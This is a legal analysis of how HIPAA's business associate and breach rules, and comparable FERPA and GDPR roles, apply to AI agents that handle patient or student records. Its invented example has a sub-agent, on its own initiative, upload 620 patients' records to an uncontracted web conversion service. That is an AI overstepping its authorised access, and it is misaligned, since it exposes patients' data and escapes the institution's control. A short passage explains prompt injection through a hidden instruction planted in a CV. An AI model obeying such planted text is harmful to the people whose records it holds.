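# AI Agents with Access to Protected Data: How Well the Law of Business Associates, School Officials and Processors Fits

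## What it means for an AI agent to hold an institution's data access

Hospitals, schools and many other institutions keep records that they are not allowed to share freely. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patient records and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects student records. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every kind of personal data. All three laws let an institution give outsiders, such as a billing firm or a software company, access to protected data, provided the outsider takes on a legal role that carries duties. The outsider becomes a business associate under HIPAA, a school official under FERPA, and a processor under the GDPR.

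Legislators and regulators defined the roles of business associate, school official and processor for people and companies. Institutions now also give access to protected data to AI agents, software that uses a language model to plan steps and act through tools with limited human direction. How well the roles fit these agents depends a good deal on what the agents do with that access.

### How an AI agent carries out a task

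A language model on its own produces text. It can explain how to archive a patient's file, but it cannot act on the world directly or respond to the resulting changes, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an AI agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. When the model's output names a tool, the scaffolding runs it and feeds the result back as more text, which the model uses to produce the next step. The loop repeats until the job is finished or something stops it.

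A records clerk might ask an AI agent to get the files of everyone who left last year ready for the archive. At a hospital these are discharged patients, and at a school they are former students. The agent's model receives the request along with a list of available tools and standing instructions from the vendor, the company that supplies or runs the agent for the institution. The model's output breaks the job into parts: find the people, pull their records, put every file into the archive's format, and save the result. The model often comes from another company, the model provider, whose service the vendor's software calls over the internet. In that case, everything the model reads, including the records, passes through the model provider's computers.

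To pull the records, the AI agent needs credentials for the record system. Spain's data protection authority, in the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), explains that these may belong to the employee who set the task or to a machine account of the organisation. The credential is often an access token, which lets software use an account or database within stated limits. Whichever account the agent uses, the account's permissions, not the task, determine what the agent can read. If the clerk's account can open every file in the building, an agent using it can too, even if the job concerns only last year's leavers.

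Lawyers and engineers use "tool access" to mean an agent's ability to query databases, send messages and call outside services. Some steps in an agent's task need a service that the institution does not run, such as translation or file conversion, and each call to one sends data outside the institution. The AEPD describes such calls as partial outputs that go to third parties and never appear in the final result, so the user and the institution may not notice them, even when they contain personal data.

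The AI agent may also start or call a second AI agent, known as a sub-agent, to do part of the job. In one common design, a central planner assigns parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own tools and degree of autonomy. The sub-agent works from instructions that the first AI agent generated, which the clerk may never have read. NIST notes that organisations can deploy these systems with little to no human oversight.

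An AI agent's results can be hard to predict. According to the AEPD's guide, even a delayed reply from an outside service can change the whole plan, and mistakes accumulate over a long task: a badly worded query returns half the data, the next step treats it as complete, and every later step carries the error forward. The guide attributes this to poorly controlled implementations rather than to the technology itself. Keeping the sources, the services and their versions constant makes the system steadier, though this becomes harder as the system gains more parts. The guide also names the people whose choices determine an agent's behaviour: the developers who design and tune it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets the goal and the available tools. These people may well work for three different organisations.

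An outsider with no connection to any of them can also interfere through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Conventional databases can keep instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent the attack. The practical advice is to assume that an attacker could use any tool the AI agent can use, and to restrict the tools accordingly. This assumption is demanding for a hospital or a school, because an outsider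 could hide an instruction in a patient's letter or a student's essay.

Data can also leak without an attacker. NIST lists as a separate risk that a model nobody has tampered with may threaten confidentiality, for example by meeting the literal terms of its goal in a way its users did not want. NIST asked the public about all of these risks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that AI agents bring new security threats and that established security practice is still relevant but needs adapting.

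### Why privacy laws have roles for outsiders

Under the Privacy Rule, HIPAA's main privacy regulation, a health care provider or insurer may not use or disclose protected health information except as the rule expressly permits or requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Standards*. The exceptions are broad enough that everyday hospital work usually does not require a patient's written authorization. A government summary reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Authorized uses and disclosures* states that authorization is necessary for any purpose other than treatment, payment, health care operations or something else the rule allows.

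FERPA relies more heavily on consent. U.S. Department of Education regulations require a school to get signed and dated consent from the parent, or from a student old enough to hold the right, before it discloses identifiable information from the student's records. The consent must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. This rule also has a list of exceptions.

The US Department of Health and Human Services notes in *Business Associates* that most healthcare providers and insurers do not carry out all of their functions themselves. It would be unworkable for a hospital to collect every patient's signature before its accountant could open the books. Providers and insurers may therefore disclose patient information to outsiders such as accountants and transcriptionists if they get written assurances. The outsider promises to use the information only for the purposes the provider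 hired it for, to safeguard it, and to help the provider meet some of its legal duties.

Schools have a comparable arrangement. The Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) describes a proposal to let schools disclose records without consent to contractors, consultants, volunteers and others to whom they have outsourced services. The regulation now lets a school treat such a party as a school official if the party does work that employees would otherwise do, is under the school's "direct control" in using and maintaining the records, and follows the limits on sharing them further.

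Under the GDPR, by contrast, every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is only one of several. The party that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, usually the institution in these cases. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor.

In each case, people give up some say over who sees their records, and the recipient owes duties in return. This arrangement is reasonable as long as someone identifiable has accepted those duties and can perform them. AI agents make this arrangement harder to maintain in three areas. The first is control, which covers who can direct what the agent does with the records and who can stop it. The second is onward delegation, in which the first authorized party passes data access to another company, tool or sub-agent, and the terms on which a law allows this. The third is breach attribution, which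 means determining whose act a breach legally is, whose knowledge starts the deadline for notifying people, and who pays.

### Legal agents and AI agents

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others under a body of law confusingly called agency. The standard American statement of it is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows a wish for another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees. Such a person or company is best called a legal agent, to distinguish it from the software. The consent need not be in writing, and Kleinberger (2011) notes in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that it can be informal or merely implied.

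Control here means the right to control, so a principal who leaves a competent legal agent alone for months is still a principal. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) explains that the relationship can have legal consequences regardless of what the two sides wrote in their contract. A legal agent can change the principal's legal position towards outsiders. What the legal agent knows about matters related to the job generally counts as the principal's own knowledge in dealings with third parties. The paper calls this a legal fiction with complications, but it matters a great deal when a deadline runs from the day somebody found out.

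An employer is liable for the torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under the American Law Institute's wording, that scope includes work the employer assigned and conduct subject to the employer's control, but excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If the records clerk, hurrying to finish the archive, uploads the files to the wrong website and the mistake amounts to a tort, the institution is liable because the clerk was doing its work. If the clerk sells the files for cash, the institution has a much better defence. The rule does not automatically extend to an outside firm, because an employee in this sense is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how he or she does the work. An institution's degree of control over a vendor can therefore decide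 whether it is liable for the vendor's torts. HIPAA's penalty rules have their own agency test.

An AI agent does not meet the definition of a legal agent, which requires two consenting persons, because software is not a legal person. Riedl and Desai add that a human who misbehaves as a legal agent can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software cannot. The privacy roles have the same limit. HHS describes a business associate as a "person or entity", FERPA's list runs from contractors to any "other party", and the AEPD classes AI agents among the means of processing data, alongside other systems. No one can sign a contract with an AI agent or fine it, so the question is always which person or company holds the role.

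The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states in *Tech futures* that organisations remain responsible for the AI agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". However, a different firm can do each of these, and the ICO lists the difficulty of telling controllers from processors along the supply chain as one of the new risks.

To get past what it calls the "technological fog", the AEPD's guide advises working out the data protection roles as if people or ordinary companies were doing the job, and only then asking what the software changes. For example, an office assistant could book a business trip, an outside travel agency could book it, or an AI agent could spot the trip in the employee's calendar and buy the tickets. The data protection analysis starts out the same in all three cases.

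This is a sensible starting point that clears up much of the confusion, but it helps less with discretion. Riedl and Desai describe a principal who tells a legal agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The law gives the legal agent implied authority to do what he or she reasonably understands the task to require. An AI agent that picks an outside service makes a similar choice, but it is not a person whose reasonable understanding a court could examine. The court has to look instead to the people who built, configured or instructed the AI agent, and they may never have considered the choice.

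### The running example

The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same under each law. An institution contracts with a vendor whose AI agent does routine records work. The institution is a hospital for HIPAA, a school district for FERPA, and a hospital or school in the European Union for the GDPR. The vendor built the agent on a model provider's service and has its own contract with that provider.

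When the clerk's archive request comes in, the AI agent pulls the records of 620 people and starts a sub-agent to put them into the right format. Some of the files are old scans that none of the usual tools can open. The sub-agent finds a file-conversion service on the open web and sends it all 620 people's records. Neither the institution nor the vendor nor the model provider has a contract with the company that runs it.

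No employee of any company told the sub-agent to use the service, and no attacker had hidden an instruction in the files, so this was not prompt injection. It is an example of the other danger on NIST's list, in which an uncompromised model endangers confidentiality while carrying out its task.

The vendor learns of the upload on day 0 and tells the institution on day 50. The 620 people and the 50 days matter because breach-notification rules can depend on how many people a leak affects and how long ago someone responsible learned of it.

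## HIPAA's business associate: who holds the role when an AI agent reads patient records

In the running example, four organisations handle patient records: the hospital, the vendor, the model provider and the company behind the file-conversion service. Whether each has a role under HIPAA depends on a few definitions that HHS wrote with people and companies in mind. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, gives the wording as of July 2026.

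### Why an AI agent is neither workforce nor business associate

Under HIPAA, a covered entity is a health insurer, a clearinghouse for billing data, or a health care provider that sends claims and similar transactions electronically. The hospital is a covered entity. A business associate is a "person" who creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a covered entity's behalf for a regulated function such as billing, data analysis or practice management. Lawyers, accountants, consultants and some other professionals also count if their service involves receiving patient information.

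The definition excludes anyone who does the work as a member of the covered entity's workforce. Workforce means employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons whose conduct at work is under the covered entity's "direct control", whether or not it pays them. A business associate's workforce is defined the same way. If a business associate delegates a function, activity or service to a person outside its workforce, that person is a subcontractor. A subcontractor that handles patient information on the business associate's behalf is also a business associate.

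All of these definitions depend on the word "person", which covers human beings, trusts, estates, partnerships, corporations, professional associations and any "other entity, public or private". An argument that an AI agent is a person would have to rely on "other entity". That argument is poor, because everything else on the list can make a contract and owe a penalty, and the rules on business associates assume that a business associate can do both.

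An AI agent that a hospital runs on its own servers nearly fits the workforce definition, and falls outside it only because it is not a person. The hospital can rewrite the agent's instructions, take away its tools and switch it off in the middle of a task, which is more direct control than it has over most volunteers.

HIPAA's Security Rule, the regulation on protecting electronic patient records, requires a hospital to allow access only to those "persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). An AI agent can therefore hold access rights as a program, but the duties that go with them stay with the hospital or the business associate.

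### Four ways a hospital might use one

The AI agent has no role of its own, so how the law applies depends on who runs it and where the records go. The regulation distinguishes a use of patient information, which happens inside the organisation that holds it, from a disclosure, which is any release, transfer or provision of access outside that organisation.

If the hospital runs the AI agent and a downloaded model on its own servers, the agent's reading of the 620 files is a use. Starting a sub-agent on the same servers is also a use, and HIPAA places no more conditions on ten sub-agents than on one. No outsider receives patient information, so the hospital has no business associate for this job and carries all the duties itself. Selling the software does not make the vendor a business associate. HHS's guidance for software vendors ties the role to access to patient information, for example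 when the vendor hosts it on its own server or looks at it while fixing a fault.

A hospital can also run the AI agent itself and call a model provider's service over the internet. If the requests contain patient information, the provider is the hospital's own business associate, and the two need a contract before the hospital sends the first such request.

In the running example, the vendor runs the AI agent, so the vendor is the business associate. It therefore has duties to the government as well as to the hospital. DataGuidance's *USA* (2021), a legal guidance note, explains that the HITECH Act of 2009 made business associates directly subject to parts of HIPAA. Business associates must comply with the Security Rule, give notice of breaches and follow certain requirements of the Privacy Rule.

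Suppose the records clerk signs up for an AI agent online and connects it to the hospital's files without a business associate contract. The hospital has then breached the Privacy Rule by disclosing patient information to the company that provides the agent. The company may still be subject to HIPAA. In its commentary on the 2013 revision of the rules, HHS explained that a person becomes a business associate by meeting the definition, with or without a contract. If the clerk used the agent to do the hospital's work, there is a good case that the company received the records on the hospital's behalf, as the definition requires.

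A business associate's duties would be hard on a company that did not know it held patient records. HHS's *Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) addresses a similar problem for companies that store or process data for others over the internet. Such a company has a defence if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that a customer was storing patient information, and if it corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. It can do this by starting to comply with HIPAA, returning the information securely or, if the customer agrees, destroying it. The defence is not available if the company's ignorance came from its own willful neglect.

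The hospital has no such excuse for a missing contract. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million after HHS investigators found, among other failings, that it had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a business associate contract.

### What the contract has to promise

A hospital normally gets the written assurances it needs from a business associate through a contract. Under the rules, as reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, government bodies may instead use a memorandum of understanding that achieves the same objectives.

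The Code of Federal Regulations requires the contract to state how the business associate may use and disclose the information. With narrow exceptions, the contract cannot permit anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do itself. It must also require the business associate to use safeguards, including complying with the Security Rule for electronic records, to report any use or disclosure it learns of that the contract does not allow, and to bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

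The contract must also require the business associate to help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records, or to learn who has received them. The business associate must make its books available to HHS and, when the contract ends, return or destroy the information if feasible. The contract must let the hospital terminate it if the business associate violates a material term.

These requirements apply tolerably well to a company that runs an AI agent. The promise to return or destroy records is harder to keep once copies have passed into logs, sub-agents' working notes and the systems of outside tools, but the vendor can in principle keep track of those places. Hospitals often ask whether a model provider may train its models on their records. HHS explains that a business associate may not use patient information for its own purposes, apart from its proper management and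 administration. Training a general model to sell to other customers looks very much like a use for the provider's own purposes.

Much depends on how the contract describes the work. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* lets the parties either list the permitted purposes one by one or allow whatever is necessary to perform the services in a separate service agreement. The second wording is convenient for a billing company, whose employees know roughly what billing involves, but with an AI agent it leaves unclear what the contract permits. A vendor could argue that the sub-agent needed to convert the old scans to finish the archive, and that conversion was therefore part of the service. This argument would not excuse the choice of a company with no contract, but it might well succeed if the sub-agent had sent the scans to one of the vendor's approved suppliers for a job the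 hospital never had in mind. A hospital that wants to know which operations the AI agent can perform has to write them into the contract.

None of the required contract terms gives the hospital control over how the work is done. HHS has told covered entities that they need not monitor how a business associate carries out its safeguards or how closely it follows the contract. Direct control is part of the definition of workforce, so an outsider under the hospital's direct control would be a member of its workforce. HHS applies this to a borderline case: the hospital may treat a contractor's employee as workforce if that employee works mainly on its premises.

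For AI agents, this makes HIPAA easy to satisfy on paper. A hospital does not have to understand how the vendor's software selects its next step, just as it does not have to understand how its accountant fills in a spreadsheet. The hospital can therefore meet the contract rule without seeing the list of tools the AI agent can call. The Security Rule partly addresses this by requiring the hospital to analyse the risks to its electronic records, and an AI agent with a login to the record system is one of those risks.

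A hospital is itself out of compliance if it knows of a "pattern of activity or practice" by its business associate that amounts to a material breach of the contract and does nothing. It must take reasonable steps to end the violation and, if those steps fail, terminate the contract where feasible.

The word "pattern" is hard to apply to software. When a careless employee at a billing firm makes a mistake, the firm can retrain or dismiss that employee. An AI agent that once uploaded files to an unvetted website may do so again the next time it encounters a file it cannot open, because the model, the instructions and the tools have not changed. The hospital in the running example learns on day 50 of a single upload, which is arguably not yet a pattern. A prudent hospital would still ask the vendor at once whether the same thing had happened on other jobs, and would want the sub-agent's access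 to the open web removed before the next archive request. If the vendor answered that it had happened a dozen times, the hospital would know of a pattern and would have a duty to act.

### How access passes from one company to the next

HIPAA allows onward delegation if the same kind of contract is repeated at each step. The hospital obtains assurances from the vendor, and the vendor may disclose patient information to a subcontractor if it obtains the same kind of assurances from that subcontractor. The subcontractor must do the same with any subcontractor of its own. The regulation explicitly exempts a covered entity, here the hospital, from having to obtain assurances from its business associate's subcontractors.

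In the running example, the model provider receives patient records from the vendor's software, so it is a subcontractor and a business associate. The vendor needs a HIPAA contract with it, and an ordinary commercial agreement would not be enough. If the model provider rents its computers from a cloud host, the host is also a business associate and needs a HIPAA contract with the model provider. Under HHS's cloud guidance, this is true even if the host stores only encrypted records and does not have the key.

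A tool that the vendor chose in advance, such as a translation service built into the product, joins the chain in the same way. Its operator contracts with the vendor. The hospital may never learn the operator's name, because HIPAA, unlike the GDPR, does not require the hospital to approve subcontractors in advance.

HHS explained this design in its 2013 commentary, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reprints beside the definition of subcontractor. The department wanted protection to continue even when the company doing the work had no direct relationship with the hospital. It therefore extended the duties to every company in the chain, and each contract must be at least as strict as the one above it. If the hospital forbids the vendor to use records for product development, the vendor cannot allow the model provider to do so.

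In principle, the chain of contracts holds at any length, but each contract has to exist before the records move, so somebody has to know the next recipient in advance. This is manageable with billing firms and cloud hosts, because choosing a supplier takes weeks and involves a purchasing department. An AI agent that can search for and call services will find its next recipient in seconds, in the middle of a job.

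### The file-conversion service

The sub-agent's upload illustrates this weakness, because the company that runs the file-conversion service could be a mere conduit, a subcontractor or an unauthorized recipient.

The postal service, private couriers and their electronic equivalents, such as an internet provider that only carries data, need no contract because they are conduits. HHS described this exception as narrow in 2013. A conduit looks at the information it carries only at random or infrequently, as far as the transport requires. The cloud guidance limits the exception to services that only transmit information, including any temporary storage that transmission involves. A company that stores patient information for a hospital is not a conduit, even if it never looks at that information.

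The conversion company does more than transport files, because it has to process the contents of each scan to produce a new file. This is true even if it deletes every file within a minute and no employee ever opens one, though such brief storage would make it more like a courier. HIPAA elsewhere treats changing the format of health data as substantial work, since its covered entities include clearinghouses, which are companies that turn billing data from one format into another. The conversion company is not a clearinghouse, because old scans are not billing transactions, but it would be strange to treat it as a courier when it converts a whole medical history, given that converting claims makes a company a covered entity.

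It is less clear whether the company is a subcontractor. A subcontractor is a person to whom a business associate "delegates" a function, activity or service, and the regulation does not define "delegates". In ordinary speech, to delegate is to hand over a task on purpose. One can argue that the vendor delegated nothing, because nobody there had heard of the service and the company behind it never agreed to do anything for a hospital.

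The argument that the conversion company is a subcontractor is stronger. The vendor supplied software that could pass parts of a job to outside services, and the conversion company did part of the work the vendor had agreed to do. HHS's commentary applies the definition of subcontractor even where the business associate failed to make a contract. If a company fell outside the definition whenever software chose it, protection would lapse in the way HHS wanted to prevent.

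The company's status mainly affects its own duties. If it is a subcontractor, it must protect the files under the Security Rule and report what happened to the files, subject to the 30-day defence for companies that did not know. Otherwise, HIPAA places no duties on it, and the hospital can ask it to delete the files but cannot use HIPAA to make it do so. The vendor therefore has a practical reason to tell the company promptly what the company has received.

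The vendor is at fault because the company was an unauthorized recipient, whether or not it was also a subcontractor. The vendor could disclose the records to a subcontractor only after obtaining assurances, and it had none. It is unlikely to help the vendor that no employee chose the service. In a 2022 bulletin, HHS took a similar view of website trackers, small programs that send data about visitors to advertising and analytics companies. It treated their transfers of patient information as disclosures by the hospital that had installed the tracker. A federal court in Texas struck down part of the bulletin in 2024, but the dispute was over whether a visit to a public web page reveals patient information at all.

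An older case closely resembles the running example, except that people made the mistake. Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina gave the X-ray films and related information of 17,300 patients to a company that promised to digitize the images in exchange for the silver in the films. The clinic had no business associate contract with the company, and it paid $750,000 in 2016 to settle with HHS.

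### How much the AI agent may read

The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard requires hospitals and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit patient information to what the purpose calls for, even when the recipient has a fully compliant contract. The standard applies to most administrative work, including an archive job, but not to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment.

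The Code of Federal Regulations sets out steps for applying the standard to uses inside the hospital. The hospital identifies the people or "classes of persons" in its workforce who need patient information, decides which categories of information each needs, and makes reasonable efforts to limit their access to those categories. For instance, billing staff might see insurance details and treatment codes, while records clerks see whole files.

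An AI agent belongs to no class of persons in the workforce, but it may work through a clerk's account. The hospital probably gave that account broad access because it cannot predict which file a clerk will need next, and because a clerk can open only so many files in a day. An AI agent can open far more, which removes that unwritten limit.

The general standard still applies to each use and disclosure, so the hospital cannot defend an excessive search by saying that the account allowed it. It would do better to give the AI agent its own account, which the Security Rule's reference to software programs permits, and limit that account to the job. For the archive request, the account would cover only the files of patients discharged last year. But an AI agent works out its plan as it goes, so if the hospital sets the limits too tightly, the job will stop halfway. "Reasonable efforts" leaves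 room for some excess, though how much is uncertain, given that the technology would allow a far tighter limit than any hospital could impose on a human clerk.

In the running example, pulling the 620 complete records was probably lawful. The rule forbids using an entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify it, and an archive needs the entire record. But the sub-agent uploaded all 620 people's records to the conversion company, although only some of the files were scans that the usual tools could not open. That upload would have violated the minimum necessary standard even if the company had already signed a contract.

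### What HHS has said about AI, and what is changing

HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, has addressed AI mainly in a January 2025 proposal to revise the Security Rule. According to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026), a quarterly compliance bulletin, the proposal describes electronic patient information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithms as protected under HIPAA. Hospitals and business associates would have to keep written inventories of their AI software and monitor it for vulnerabilities. HHS's cloud guidance allows hospitals to use outside hosts under a business associate contract, so the bulletin overstates the law when it says AI tools must run on encrypted internal servers.

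The proposal would also require a business associate to give the hospital, at least once a year, an expert's written analysis and a certification that it had put the required technical safeguards in place. The hospital would then have some proof as well as the vendor's promise. An inventory would help with AI agents too, though a list of installed software would not have included the conversion service, because the sub-agent found it only that day.

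None of this is in force. The bulletin gave May 2026 as the expected date for a final rule, but in July the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported that the office had put it off until July 2027. HHS has also moved the project from the "final rule stage" of its agenda to "long-term actions", which usually means low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *Update on Amendments to HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules*. The firm thinks HHS may eventually adopt only the less controversial parts.

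Changes to the Privacy Rule have moved faster. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, reports that HHS published a final rule on 19 November 2026 and that it takes effect on 19 January 2027. The rule covers care coordination and patients' access to their own records. According to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, and must comply 180 days after the rule takes effect. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) had listed a new exception to the minimum necessary standard among the possible changes. The exception that HHS proposed in 2021 was for coordinating the care of individual patients, so it would not have covered an archive job.

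For business associate contracts, the shorter deadline matters most. A hospital must answer the patient on time even if the vendor holds the records. HIPAA Path's compliance checklist, *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline*, therefore advises hospitals to specify in the contract or in working procedures how quickly the vendor must return the records.

Existing contracts get extra time. According to the checklist, a contract signed before 19 November 2026 that meets the current rules can remain in use until January 2028, unless the parties renew or change it after the compliance date in July 2027. The contract also loses the extra time, according to the checklist, if the parties change it between January and July 2027. A hospital that amends an old vendor contract in those months, perhaps to restrict the tools an AI agent may call, would have to bring the whole contract up to the new rules by July.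 The checklist's dates are a day or so earlier than GAO's, so a hospital should check them against the rule itself.

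## Who answers for a breach under HIPAA

The sub-agent's upload violated the Privacy Rule because the vendor had no assurances from the conversion company. Someone has to tell the 620 patients only if the upload was also a "breach", which HIPAA defines separately. Whether the vendor was the hospital's legal agent largely determines who must pay and the deadline for telling the patients.

### When a wrongful use or disclosure is a breach

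The eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, the text of HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule as of June 2026, defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient information that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information. The rule presumes that any such incident the Privacy Rule does not permit is a breach, unless the hospital or vendor shows a low probability that the information was compromised. Its risk assessment must cover at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who used or received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

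The presumption dates from 2013. An earlier version of the rule required notice only if the patient faced a significant risk of harm, and about 60 of the roughly 70 comments on that test supported it. HHS dropped the test as too subjective. The department also rejected a proposal to require a letter after every violation, because frequent letters about trivial incidents could make patients anxious and eventually indifferent. One of its examples is a fax sent to the wrong doctor, who calls to report the mistake after destroying the pages.

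The upload is much more serious than the fax. The files contained names and whole medical histories. HHS also gives weight to whether the recipient has a legal duty to protect the information, so the doubt about the conversion company's status matters again. If the company was a subcontractor, it had duties under HIPAA, but it probably wasn't carrying them out, since it did not know it held patient records.

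To explain whether anyone acquired or viewed the information, HHS contrasts a stolen laptop, recovered with forensic proof that nobody opened the files, with a letter that the wrong person opened and read. The conversion service had to open every scan, so the company acquired them even if no human being looked at one.

The vendor could still reduce the risk by getting the company to confirm in writing that it has deleted everything. HHS warns that such assurances from some third parties may not be enough, and the unknown operator of a free website would be a good example. Without solid proof, the hospital should treat the upload as a breach. HIPAA does not require notice if encryption prevents the recipient from reading the information, but the service could only convert files it could read.

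An AI agent can also cause a breach without sending data outside the hospital. Suppose the agent had opened 5,000 files to find the right 620. If this was more than the job reasonably required, it was an impermissible use, and HHS refused to exempt such violations from the breach rule. The hospital could probably show a low probability of compromise, since no outsider saw anything, but it would have to do the assessment and keep it on file. This could take much more work when software reads thousands of files a day than when an employee occasionally opens the wrong chart.

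### Whether the good-faith exception covers software

The rule does not count some harmless mistakes as breaches. One exception covers the unintentional acquisition, access or use of information by a "workforce member or person acting under the authority" of a hospital or business associate. The person must have acted in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and the mistake must not lead to a further violation. According to HHS, the exception can cover business associates and subcontractors as well as employees, but not employees who snoop.

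Read literally, the exception cannot apply to an AI agent that opened 5,000 files, because software is not a person and good faith is a state of mind. The hospital has a better argument if it attributes the access to the software's vendor, which is a legal person acting under the hospital's authority. The vendor did not intend the extra reading, and it acted in good faith if it had set and tested sensible limits. The purpose of the exception also supports this argument, because when a record is opened by accident and the information goes no further, the patient suffers about the same harm whether a clerk or a program opened it.

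The scope of authority is more difficult. The clerk's login opens every file in the hospital, but the job covered only last year's discharges. It makes more sense to tie authority to the task, with some room for honest error, than to whatever the account permits, because the condition would then exclude almost nothing. HHS accepts that certain violations of the minimum necessary standard fall within the exception. An AI agent that opened the wrong files because of one badly worded query would probably qualify. The exception should not protect a vendor that knew its software routinely opened everything.

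The good-faith exception does not cover the upload, because the upload is a disclosure. A separate exception covers inadvertent disclosures, but only when the sender and recipient are both authorised to see patient information at the same organisation or within certain joint arrangements between health care providers.

Another exception covers a recipient who could not reasonably have kept the information. HHS gives the example of a nurse who hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back before the patient could have read them. A conversion site only partly resembles that patient, because a company with a copy on its server is able to keep it, even if it promises to delete files within a minute.

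Even when a mistake qualifies for an exception, HHS treats any later impermissible use or disclosure of the same information as a new incident. If an AI agent stores notes from files it should not have opened and includes them in a report to another customer, the hospital may have a breach months after it closed the first inquiry.

### When the hospital pays for the vendor's violation

The vendor is liable for its own violations, and the hospital can also be liable for them under section 160.402(c) of the regulations. As the law firm Holland & Hart quotes it, the section makes a covered entity liable for a civil money penalty for the acts and omissions of any legal agent, "including a workforce member or business associate", within the scope of the agency. A parallel provision makes the vendor liable for subcontractors that are its legal agents. The federal common law of agency determines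 who is a legal agent. Software cannot be one, so the hospital can be liable for the AI agent's acts only through its liability for the vendor.

Before 2013, a hospital with a proper contract was not liable for violations by a business associate acting as its legal agent, unless the hospital had ignored a known pattern of violations. HHS removed that protection, but it still says in an FAQ on its website that covered entities are not "responsible or liable for the actions of" their business associates. That answer fits the older rule and is wrong about any business associate that is a legal agent.

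Under the agency test in HHS's 2013 commentary, the essential factor is the hospital's right to control how the business associate performs the service. The clearest sign of that right is authority to give "interim instructions", meaning instructions while the work is going on. A business associate is generally a legal agent if the contract lets the hospital direct the work after the relationship has begun, but generally not if the hospital can only amend the contract or sue. For example, if a contract requires the business associate to give patients access to their records on the hospital's instructions, HHS would find an agency relationship for that activity. A business associate can therefore be a legal agent for one part of its work and not for another.

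As in agency law generally, the contract's labels do not settle whether a firm is an agent, and a right of control counts even if it is never used. A small clinic that hires a firm to strip identifying details from its records probably lacks the expertise to tell the firm how to do it, so HHS thinks the firm would likely not be the clinic's legal agent.

If the vendor is a legal agent, the hospital is liable only for what the vendor does within the scope of the agency. HHS reads that scope broadly to include careless work, mistakes and even conduct that disregards the hospital's specific instructions, as long as it happens in the course of the assigned work. The scope does not include conduct solely for the vendor's own benefit. The upload was an attempt to finish the archive, so it would probably fall within the scope even if the hospital had banned outside websites. Training a new product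 on the 620 files would probably fall outside it.

The hospital's best reply is that HHS also considers whether the hospital reasonably expected the conduct. A records manager might never have expected archiving software to search for a website. This reply is weaker if the vendor's sales material advertised an AI agent that finds its own tools.

### Whether a prompt is an interim instruction

In 2013 an interim instruction would typically have been a phone call or an email to someone at the vendor. The clerk's prompt goes straight to the vendor's software, which may finish the job before anyone at the vendor reads the prompt.

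The vendor's client could argue that a prompt only orders work and does not control how the work is done. A hospital that sends a recording to a transcription firm tells the firm which recording to type up, but that alone hardly gives the hospital control over the typing. The archive request likewise names the files and the desired result. The vendor wrote the standing instructions and chose the model. Most clerks could not direct the choice of a conversion tool, just as the small clinic could not direct the removal of identifying details.

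An AI agent, however, can take direction throughout a job. The hospital's clerk can tell it to skip the psychiatric notes, change the format, stay off the open web or stop. Customers pay for the ability to give such instructions, and the contract presumably gives them the right to do so. The clerk instructs the software rather than the vendor, but a vendor that agrees to do the work through software that follows the hospital's instructions has arguably agreed to follow them itself.

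The answer probably depends on how much the hospital can change. If its staff can only submit jobs and collect results, the vendor resembles the transcription firm. If they can rewrite the standing instructions, approve or refuse each tool and halt a task, that is probably enough control for HHS to treat the vendor as the hospital's agent. Because agency can exist for a single activity, the choice of outside tools needs a separate analysis. If the contract let the hospital forbid outside services in the middle of the job, the hospital had a right to control the step that went wrong. It would matter little that the clerk never thought to use that right.

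### Day 60 or day 110

A hospital must notify patients "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 calendar days after it discovers a breach. A business associate has the same 60-day limit for telling the hospital. In both cases, the breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. HHS rejected requests to delay the start of the 60 days until managers hear of the incident or until the investigation ends.

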